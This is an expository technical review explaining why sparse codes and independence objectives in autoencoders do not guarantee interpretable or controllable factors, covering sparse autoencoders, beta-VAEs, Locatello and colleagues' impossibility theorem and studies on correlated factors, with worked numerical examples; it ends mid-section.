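# Sparse and Disentangled Representations: Why Sparsity Does Not Guarantee Interpretable or Controllable Factors

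## Sparse codes and disentangled factors: what they are and what they were expected to give

An autoencoder is a neural network that reconstructs its input from an intermediate list of numbers called the code. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Each number in the code is called a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the reconstruction is close to the original, and it requires no labels.

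Researchers usually want the code rather than the copy, because a good code might list the factors, meaning the properties that vary in the data, such as how large an object is, where the light comes from, or whether a sentence is in the past tense. Training for accurate copying alone doesn't make latents line up with factors, since a decoder that can rebuild the input from two latents could equally well rebuild it from their sum and difference. Researchers therefore add a second term to the training objective. One such term makes the code sparse, meaning that only a few latents are non-zero for any one input. Another pushes the latents towards statistical independence, as a route to a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own latent, up to reordering and rescaling. In an entangled representation, single latents mix several factors. Researchers hoped that either term would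 let them learn one fact about the input from each latent, or change one thing in the output by adjusting it.

### Codes with few active latents

The sparse objective adds a penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(c)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $c$ the code. $S$ is a penalty that grows as activity spreads over more latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$ relative to reconstruction error. The decoder is usually linear, so $\hat{x}=\sum_i c_i d_i$. The directions $d_i$ are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary.

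The most literal choice for $S$ is L0, the number of non-zero latents. Gradient descent cannot use L0 because a count jumps from one whole number to the next, so the usual substitute is L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Under L1, a latent at 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as a latent at 1, whereas under L0 both add the same amount. A network could also lower the L1 penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening all its atoms. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents this. A third method, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, which caps L0 at $k$ without a penalty.

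Sparse coding comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They started from efficient coding, the proposal that a sensory system should describe its input with outputs that are as independent of one another as possible. When outputs depend on each other, their separate entropies add up to more than their joint entropy. Lowering the entropy of each output therefore reduces the dependence between them, provided the code keeps its information. An output that is nearly always zero has low entropy, so sparsity was a means to independence from the beginning. This is one reason sparse coding and disentanglement are easy to confuse.

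Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. The atoms became small oriented edges at several scales, much like the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, had not produced such edges. Olshausen and Field's *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) reported similar results with three different sparsity penalties, including L1.

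A smaller experiment in the first of these papers matters more for the question of true factors. Olshausen and Field built artificial images from known sparse ingredients: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping wave-like patches called Gabor functions. The algorithm found the ingredients every time, including the overlapping ones. Natural photographs don't allow this check because nobody knows their true ingredients. The resemblance between the learned atoms and cortical cells is evidence for a theory of the cortex, but only weak evidence that edges are the factors of a photograph.

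A later paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on codes with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. Such codes turned out to be needed for language models, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. From here on, a feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one factor or concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered superposition as an explanation for the neurons' mixed responses. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions because their directions overlap.

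Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) classifies the outcomes of the same toy model by comparing the number of represented features with the number of dimensions. As long as the features do not outnumber the dimensions, their directions can stay at right angles. Beyond that number they must overlap, at first with some features still missing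 and eventually with all of them represented.

Sparsity can make it possible to recover three features from two numbers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each colour is the sum of these arrows, scaled by how much of each it contains. A dark red made of one third red then lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. If at most two of the three can be active, each point corresponds to only one colour, but salmon can no longer be represented because it uses all three.

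Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple readout can identify which of $n$ features in $d$ dimensions are active, provided that the feature directions are well spread and few features are active at once. The number that can be active at once is of order $d/\log n$ if the active features are chosen at random, and of order $\sqrt{d}$ if the guarantee must cover every possible combination. Their readout uses the true directions, which an outside observer of a language model has to find first.

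Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for that job: a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse code over a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the plainest designs:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c,\qquad \mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\|c\|_1$$

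Here $x$ is an activation vector from the language model, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the rows of $M$ are the atoms. A dictionary twice as large as a 512-dimensional layer has 1,024 latents.

To measure how interpretable the latents were, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from sample texts, then use that description to predict how active the latent would be on other texts. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE latents scored much higher than single neurons, random directions and principal components in early layers, but only slightly higher in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents of one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the description of the highest-scoring one combined the number 5 with some personal names and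 nouns.

Cunningham and colleagues also stated the broader expectation that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the true features behind the data, and they cited experiments and theory to support it. This expectation persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which presents SAEs as a projection into a space "where features are approximately monosemantic", meaning each stands for roughly one thing.

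### Codes with independent latents

The other tradition grew out of models that generate images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. Its encoder gives each latent a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ instead of a single value. Training draws a random code $z$ from the resulting distribution $q(z|x)$, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that draw. The quantity to minimise is

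$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is reconstruction error, which for a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise is squared error up to constants. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of codes for this input lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. For Gaussian codes it equals $\tfrac12\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2)$, which is zero when no latent carries information about the input. Encoding more information therefore improves the objective only if it reduces reconstruction error enough to offset the increase in KL divergence.

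An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. Irina Higgins and colleagues raised it above 1 in *beta-VAE* (2017), aiming for disentanglement. Averaged over the whole dataset, the KL term equals the amount of information the code carries about the input plus the distance of the distribution of all codes taken together from the prior. A heavier penalty therefore limits the information in the code and also pushes its latents, across the dataset, towards independence. If the factors in the world were independent too, it seemed plausible that the code with the lowest penalty that still reconstructed the input well would give each factor its own latent.

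The decoded images were persuasive because changing one latent could rotate a chair while leaving the rest of it much the same. Researchers also hoped for practical gains. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier arguments that disentangled representations should be interpretable and should help with later tasks because a system can recombine factors it has already learned in new ways.

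### Why zeros pick out the axes

Independence turns out to be a weaker guide than it looks, and two factors are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent. Each is 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and 1 on the remaining 10 per cent. The input is simply the pair $(z_1,z_2)$. The code may be that pair or any rotation of it:

$$c_1=z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta,\qquad c_2=-z_1\sin\theta+z_2\cos\theta$$

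A linear decoder can undo any rotation, so reconstruction is perfect at every angle $\theta$ and the penalty alone decides between them.

Both factors are zero on 81 per cent of inputs, where the L1 penalty is zero for any code. Exactly one factor is active on 18 per cent. The penalty is then 1 on the true axes and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ at 45 degrees, where the single factor leaks into both latents. Both factors are active on the remaining 1 per cent. The rotated code has the lower penalty there, 1.41 against 2, but these inputs are too rare to offset its higher penalty on the 18 per cent. The average penalty is 0.20 on the true axes and 0.27 at 45 degrees, and it is also above 0.20 at the angles in between. The average number of active latents (L0) is also lower on the true axes, at 0.20 against 0.37 at 45 degrees.

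If both factors are instead independent standard normals, neither is ever exactly zero, and rotating the pair gives another pair of independent standard normals. At every angle, reconstruction is still perfect, the average L1 penalty is 1.60, and the latents are equally independent, so nothing in the data identifies the true axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) draws the same contrast between dense codes, which can be rotated freely, and data that tend to activate one coordinate at a time, which single out particular coordinates. A VAE's usual prior has the same rotational symmetry, which allows a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

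The sparse code also recovers the true factors only under certain conditions. In the same example, the true axes no longer give the lowest penalty once each factor is active on more than about 59 per cent of inputs. Correlation can also prevent recovery, even when the factors are rarely active. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always active together, a single latent pointing between them has a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for the two true latents, so minimising the penalty favours merging them. Zhao makes the strong general claim that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without additional assumptions. The example is also a favourable case because it has only two atoms, at right angles. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions must meet further conditions for its sparse code to be unique.

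### Four properties under one name

Saying that each latent in a trained model looks like one factor can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

Disentanglement can mean that the latents recover the true factors, up to reordering and rescaling. Factors are identifiable when the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from such changes. More than one set of factors can count as true, however. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes a circuit with four measurable quantities (temperature, resistance, current and voltage). Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage follows from current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that holds only temperature and current loses no information, but one that holds all four is just as correct, and which is preferable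 depends on what the code is for.

It can mean that the latents are interpretable, so that someone can describe what makes a latent active and use that description to predict its activity on inputs they have not seen. Recovery does not require interpretability. Elhage and colleagues point out that a protein-folding model might discover an important chemical structure that no human at first understands.

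It can mean that a latent stays valid under distribution shift, when the data people later use the model on differs from the training data. The dangerous shifts are those that break a spurious correlation, a link between two factors that holds in the training data but not in general.

It can also mean separate control, where setting the latent to a new value changes one factor in the output and leaves the others unchanged. Changing a model's behaviour this way, or by adding a direction to its activations, is called steering.

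A latent can pass the usual test of interpretability and still have the wrong label. In a hypothetical example, an SAE is trained on a language model's activations as the model processes a shop's email. Complaints in this mailbox are nearly always in the past tense ("the kettle arrived broken"), and praise is nearly always in the present ("it works beautifully"). One latent is active only on the past tense. A staff member looks at the examples that activate it most strongly, finds complaint after complaint, and labels it "complaint". The latent passes the test because this label predicts its activity very well on this mailbox. A month later, customers begin to write "the kettle leaks". The latent stays at zero, so the complaint filter that the shop built on it misses these messages.

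The latent had tracked tense perfectly all along. It had recovered a true factor, but the staff had given it the wrong name. It still may not control tense separately. If the model's later layers have learned the same correlation between tense and tone, raising the latent might well shift the model's replies into the past tense and also make their tone more negative.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) highlights a finding by Dana Arad and colleagues that the latents that detect a concept in a model's input barely overlap with those that control it in the output.

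### Two scores for recovery

Researchers who generate their own data know the true factors and can score a code against them. One such score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with a latent and averages the absolute correlations. Versions differ in how they form the pairs. Joshi and colleagues describe an optimal one-to-one matching, while Mueller and colleagues take the best latent for each concept, so two concepts can share a latent.

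The DCI scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, begin with a probe, a model trained with labels to predict the factors from the latents. (A linear probe is the simplest kind.) Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. For $K$ factors and $L$ latents, Eastwood and colleagues define

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

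Disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness $C_j$ is 1 if a single latent predicts factor $j$ and 0 if every latent contributes equally. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. The overall $C$ is an unweighted average over factors, while the overall $D$ gives more weight to latents that matter more. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) acknowledges that "disentanglement" is also a common umbrella term for all three scores. Eastwood and colleagues add a score called explicitness, which is high when a very simple probe already extracts all the available information.

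The table compares two invented codes for sentences that vary independently in tense (past or present) and sentiment (negative, neutral or positive, in equal shares). In the split code, latent S1 encodes tense, S2 is active on positive sentences and S3 is active on negative ones. In the mixed code, tense and sentiment are first scaled to equal variance, then M1 is their sum and M2 is their difference.

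| Latent | Importance for tense | Importance for sentiment | Correlation with tense | Correlation with sentiment | Disentanglement of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| S3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| M1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Correlations are absolute values. Both codes have an informativeness of 1, because a linear probe recovers both factors exactly from either. The split code has a disentanglement of 1. Its completeness is 1 for tense but only $1-\log_3 2\approx0.37$ for sentiment, which needs two latents, so the average is 0.68. Its MCC is 0.93. The mixed code has no clean latent and scores 0 for both disentanglement and completeness, but its MCC is still 0.71.

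Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all three DCI scores equal 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many latents as factors, then the latents are the true factors up to order and sign. Perfect scores under these conditions establish recovery, the first of the four properties. Neither MCC nor DCI involves a human reader or an intervention on a latent, and a score on one dataset does not guarantee a similar score on data from a shifted distribution.

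Imperfect scores are harder to interpret, especially when the factors are correlated. If tense and sentiment in the table had a correlation of 0.8, M1 would correlate at 0.95 with both, and the best-latent version of MCC would rise from 0.71 to 0.95 with no change to the code. Joshi and colleagues show that correlation also inflates the one-to-one version, which for linear mixtures in general approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. Mueller and colleagues avoid this inflation by computing their MCC on test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

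Large codes can also score well by chance, because some of their thousands of latents will happen to match a factor. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, with half as many latents as samples, pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83. They advise against trusting the score once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. Work on language models routinely exceeds this limit. Mueller and colleagues remove much of the effect of chance by choosing each latent on one dataset and measuring its correlation on another. Larger codes can also inflate DCI. For linearly mixed codes, Joshi and colleagues saw disentanglement rise from about 0.42 with one and a half latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the codes were as mixed as before.

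## Over 12,000 image models and the proof that independent latents are not unique

By 2019 the β-VAE had several successors designed to disentangle better. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models to compare six methods from this family under equal conditions. The choice of method explained little more than a third of the variation in disentanglement scores. They also proved that unsupervised disentanglement cannot work on arbitrary data, and the proof covers sparse priors as well as Gaussian ones.

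### Rotating the factors without changing the images

Suppose that two factors, an object's size $z_1$ and its brightness $z_2$, are independent standard normals, and that some function $g$ turns them into an image, $x=g(z_1,z_2)$. The function can be as complicated as anyone likes. Now turn the pair through 45 degrees:

$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Like any rotation of two independent standard normals, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent standard normals too, because the joint density depends only on the sum of squares, which the turn leaves unchanged. The next step is to build a second decoder that undoes the turn before it draws anything:

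$$\tilde g(w_1,w_2)=g\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Drawing $w_1$ and $w_2$ at random and passing them to $\tilde g$ produces the same images, with the same probabilities, as drawing $z_1$ and $z_2$ and passing them to $g$. But each $w$ mixes both factors. An object with size 1 and brightness 1 has $w_1=1.41$ and $w_2=0$. Increasing $w_1$ by 1 while keeping $w_2$ fixed raises both size and brightness to 1.71.

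An autoencoder whose latents match $z_1$ and $z_2$ perfectly is therefore entangled with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the images don't show which pair generated them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not help, because both pairs give the same distribution of images. People would pick size and brightness over "size plus brightness" because of a preference that doesn't come from the data.

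The normal prior makes this easy because rotation leaves it unchanged, but a sparse prior does not prevent it. A common sparse prior is the Laplace distribution, with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|z|}$, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. (The L1 penalty is the negative logarithm of this density, up to a constant.) Rotating Laplace latents by 45 degrees would change their distribution, so Locatello and colleagues first transform the variables to be normal. Their theorem holds for two or more factors with any prior that has a density and independent coordinates. For every such prior, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

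To construct one, first replace each $z_i$ by its cumulative probability $F_i(z_i)$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Then apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns the uniform variables into standard normals. Rotate these with an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries, and finally reverse the first two steps:

$$f(z)=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

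Every step except $A$ acts on one coordinate at a time, so only $A$ mixes the coordinates. $A$ is applied while the variables are normal, when a rotation doesn't change their joint distribution.

Suppose an image has two Laplace factors with values $z=(3,0)$, so only the first is active. Converting each factor to a standard normal variable gives $(1.96,0)$, rotating by 45 degrees gives $(1.39,-1.39)$, and converting back to Laplace gives $(1.80,-1.80)$. One active factor has become two active latents, and the image's L1 penalty has risen from 3 to 3.6. The same steps take an image with $z=(1.80,1.80)$ to $(3,0)$, which lowers its penalty. The average penalty over all images stays the same because the distribution of the latents does not change. A sparse prior alone therefore does not identify the factors when the decoder may be any nonlinear function.

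The theorem applies only to priors with a density, so it does not cover sparse codes whose factors are exactly zero on most inputs, like those in the earlier two-factor example. It does cover Laplace factors, which are often near zero but almost never exactly zero.

### Linear mixtures are different

In that earlier example, the rotated code did have a higher penalty than the true one. The decoder there was linear, so the only alternatives were linear remixes of the factors, which can be told apart from the true factors. If two independent Laplace factors are rotated by 45 degrees, the resulting latents are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large value of either factor makes both latents large. Making them independent again requires a nonlinear transformation, which a linear decoder cannot undo.

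Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method that exploits this. It assumes that the observations are a linear mixture $x=As$ of independent factors $s$, and it looks for linear combinations of $x$ that are independent. Pierre Comon proved that this recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that this works because two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a more intuitive explanation, which is that a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so searching for the least Gaussian combinations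 recovers the original factors.

Sparse factors are one kind of non-Gaussian factor, and uniform factors would also work. Since a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has a linear decoder, the impossibility theorem does not apply to it directly. Comon's guarantee, in its basic form, does not apply directly either, because it assumes as many factors as observed variables, and an SAE usually has far more atoms than input dimensions.

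ICA researchers already knew about the nonlinear problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, had shown that an unrestricted mixing function always leaves infinitely many solutions, and Locatello and colleagues credit their 1999 journal paper on the subject. The Darmois construction is a simple way to produce such solutions. The first latent is the brightness of any pixel. The second is the rank of another pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, among all images that share the first pixel's value. That rank is uniform whatever the first pixel's value is, so the two latents are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that starting from a different variable gives a different solution, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed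 variable could count as a true component if independence were the only criterion. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit pair of latent spaces in which every coordinate of one mixes all the coordinates of the other.

### Six methods and fifty seeds

A proof about arbitrary data leaves open how the methods do on the data that researchers actually use. The six methods in the 2019 study all add something to the VAE objective:

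- AnnealedVAE limits the information in the code, as β-VAE does, but loosens the limit during training, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero when the latents are independent.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity. The first does this for the encoder's means, the second for the codes drawn at random around them.

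Locatello and colleagues gave every method the same convolutional network with ten latents. They tried six strengths of the extra term and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights. With seven datasets, that makes 12,600 models. Four of the datasets were dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and three harder versions of it with random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The other three (Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D) contain pictures of three-dimensional objects. The true factors are known in all seven, so the study could score every model on six measures, including DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, MIG measures how much more information the most informative latent carries than the second most informative, as a share of the factor's entropy.

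Stronger penalties generally made the codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's noise-free means as the representation, and for most methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew. DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the means directly, was the exception.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily. In a regression for each dataset and measure, the method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, which leaves 41 per cent to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed could often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The shares varied widely between datasets. For one measure, the method explained 1 per cent of the variance on Cars3D and 89 per cent on the *Scream* images. The shares also depend on which penalty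 strengths the study tested, and a method might have done better with others.

Large differences between runs would matter less if we could pick out the good ones. But all the disentanglement scores need labels or full knowledge of how the images were made, and anyone who has either could use it in training instead. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need neither, but reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and total correlation had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also found no rule of thumb for the penalty strength that held across datasets.

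They also tried borrowing settings from a dataset that has labels. In each trial they picked the method and strength that had scored best under one seed, retrained with another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and measure, the picked setting did at least as well as the random one in 80.7 per cent of trials, but picking settings this way is of little use in practice because it requires labels for that dataset. On a different dataset the share fell to 59.3 per cent, and when the measure changed too it fell to 54.9 per cent, barely better than chance.

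The study then tested whether disentanglement lets later learning use fewer examples, one of its promised benefits. Logistic regression or boosted decision trees were trained to predict the true factors from the code. The study measured efficiency as accuracy after 100 training examples divided by accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement was associated with higher accuracy on the dSprites family and to some degree on Shapes3D, but it did not reliably improve efficiency. This is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it may seem, because few of the models were well disentangled and a boosted tree can predict each factor separately from a fairly mixed code.

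### The enlarged study

The following year, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models. It added a dataset of real photographs of a robotic arm and a seventh measure, the interventional robustness score, which records how much a latent moves when factors other than its own change. The main conclusions held. Borrowed settings did at least as well as random ones in 81.9 per cent of trials when the dataset and measure stayed the same, 59.6 per cent when only the dataset changed, and 52.7 per cent when both changed.

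The text of the enlarged study repeats the figures of 37 and 59 per cent for explained variance, but the values in its table average about 43 and 64. Most of the increase comes from the new measure, for which the method alone explains about 70 per cent. Without that measure, the averages are about 38 and 60. The claim that method matters less than luck and tuning therefore holds for the original six measures but not for the new one.

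The measures also gave conflicting rankings. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent at a time and inspected the images. The first scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). Which model appears better therefore depends on which score a paper reports. The two scores penalise different faults, since MIG drops when several latents share one factor and so behaves more like DCI completeness.

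These results all come from a single network design trained on images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values each appear equally often. Neither study included correlated factors, which are the norm outside such datasets.

### Why VAEs disentangle at all

One reply to the theorem is that nobody trains on arbitrary data with an arbitrary decoder. Locatello and colleagues accept this. They say that success requires a model with an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and data for which that tendency leads to the true factors.

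VAEs evidently have some such bias, because β-VAE latents often line up with factors that people recognise. The ideal VAE objective does not explain this alignment, since with a standard normal prior it has the same value for every rotation of the code. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) acknowledged that the cause was unknown. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced the alignment to the noise in practical VAEs, which is made independent for each latent for convenience. This restriction breaks the rotational symmetry.

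Their worked example has a linear decoder with two latents and three outputs:

$$(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\ -3x+y,\ 5x-y)$$

Noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ in $x$ and $\sigma_y^2$ in $y$ adds an expected squared error of $50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$, because $4^2+3^2+5^2=50$ and $1^2+1^2+1^2=3$. The KL term penalizes precision through the logarithms of the variances, so a given penalty fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If the product is 1, the best split puts little noise in $x$ and a lot in $y$, and the error is $2\sqrt{50\cdot3}\approx24.5$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the coefficients from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the smallest possible error to 52.4. The rotated code carries the same information with more than twice the error, because its two latents affect the error about equally and training gains little by making one more precise than the other.

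Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version for the regime where each latent is either precise or switched off. Their test models were in this regime for over 90 per cent of training. The loss due to noise is lowest when small changes in different latents move the output in perpendicular directions, which makes a VAE behave locally like principal component analysis (PCA). When they let the noise be correlated across latents, which restores the symmetry, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

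However, principal directions are not the same as factors. In the worked example, the two output directions are not quite perpendicular, and turning the code by about another 5 degrees lowers the error from 24.5 to 23.2. If $x$ and $y$ were the true factors, the optimum would be slightly misaligned with them. If two factors moved the output in perpendicular directions by equal amounts, every rotation would give the same error and the bias would vanish.

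In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) directly tested how far the success of VAEs depends on convenient data. They trained β-VAEs from several random starts and kept the most and least disentangled models. Then they trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image that made the entangled code easier to decode and the disentangled one harder, without changing the factors behind the images. On Shapes3D, no pixel changed by more than 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09. With random noise of the same size it was 0.66, so the drop came from the structure of the pattern.

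The result on dSprites is less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but plain noise alone lowered it to 0.14, and FactorVAE did worse with the noise than with the designed pattern. The Shapes3D result is still strong evidence that a β-VAE's good scores on that dataset depend on how the pixels happen to vary. It also suggests why the seed mattered so much in the large studies. If entangled and disentangled codes are both nearly optimal, the starting weights may determine which one the model learns. Zietlow and colleagues left open whether natural images have this convenient structure.

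### What has changed since

The theorem still holds, but doubts about the usefulness of disentangled codes have softened. In the enlarged study, Locatello and colleagues cite 2019 work by van Steenkiste and colleagues, who found that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning, in which a model must reason about how factors change across a series of images. In another 2019 paper, Locatello and a partly different team found that such codes can limit how much an unobserved sensitive attribute influences a later prediction. Both tasks depend on how the code is organised, but simply reading off the factors may not.

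There has also been some progress in picking models without labels. In 2019, Duan and colleagues proposed a heuristic that favours settings whose separately trained models agree with one another. But agreement doesn't prove that the models found the true factors, since a shared bias could lead them all to the same wrong axes. Locatello and colleagues recommend using a limited number of labels, or weaker hints about which images share a factor.

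Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extra information, such as the order of observations in time, can make the factors identifiable even under a nonlinear decoder. Such a proof does not guarantee that a trained network relies on the extra information. Zietlow and colleagues tested two methods that use time. Slow-VAE has an identifiability proof but is still a VAE, and its MIG fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on the altered Shapes3D images. Permutation contrastive learning is not a VAE and learns by distinguishing real sequences from shuffled ones. Its MIG rose from 0.44 to 0.47.

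## Image models trained on correlated factors

The two large VAE studies used images with independent factors, but factors in real images can be correlated. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, so a single latent for overall size would almost suffice for a network trained on photographs of people. Separate latents for height and foot length would still be more useful, because the link between the two may differ in another population. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) use this example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* to introduce a study of 4,260 models trained on images with deliberately correlated factors. They also proved that, under correlation, a disentangled code fits a VAE's independent prior worse than an entangled one.

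### Why an entangled code fits better

When the factors are independent, a suitably rotated code fits the images as well as the disentangled one. When they are correlated, an entangled code fits better. Proposition 1 of the study assumes that the prior has independent coordinates, that the factors are dependent, and that some smooth, invertible function maps the distribution of the factors onto the prior. Under these assumptions, a model can match the true distribution of images only if its latents are entangled.

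To generate an image, a VAE draws latents from the prior and decodes them. If each latent controls one factor and the latents are independent, the generated factors are independent too, so the model produces tall people with small feet too often. If the factors can be determined from the image, the KL divergence between true and generated images equals the KL divergence between true and generated factors, so the proof only needs to compare factors. This divergence is above zero because the true factors are correlated. An entangled decoder can reduce it to zero by turning independent latents into correlated factors.

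Two Gaussian factors $c_1$ and $c_2$, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, show the size of the effect. Their sum has variance $1+1+2(0.8)=3.6$, their difference has variance 0.4, and the covariance of the two is zero. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives

$$u=\frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}},\qquad v=\frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

Uncorrelated Gaussians are independent, so $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normals and fit the prior exactly. A decoder can recover the factors from them as $c_1=0.95u+0.32v$ and $c_2=0.95u-0.32v$.

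The disentangled code, $z_1=c_1$ and $z_2=c_2$, keeps the correlation of 0.8, which the prior lacks. Its average loss in log-likelihood per example is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)=-\tfrac12\ln 0.36\approx0.51\ \text{nats}$$

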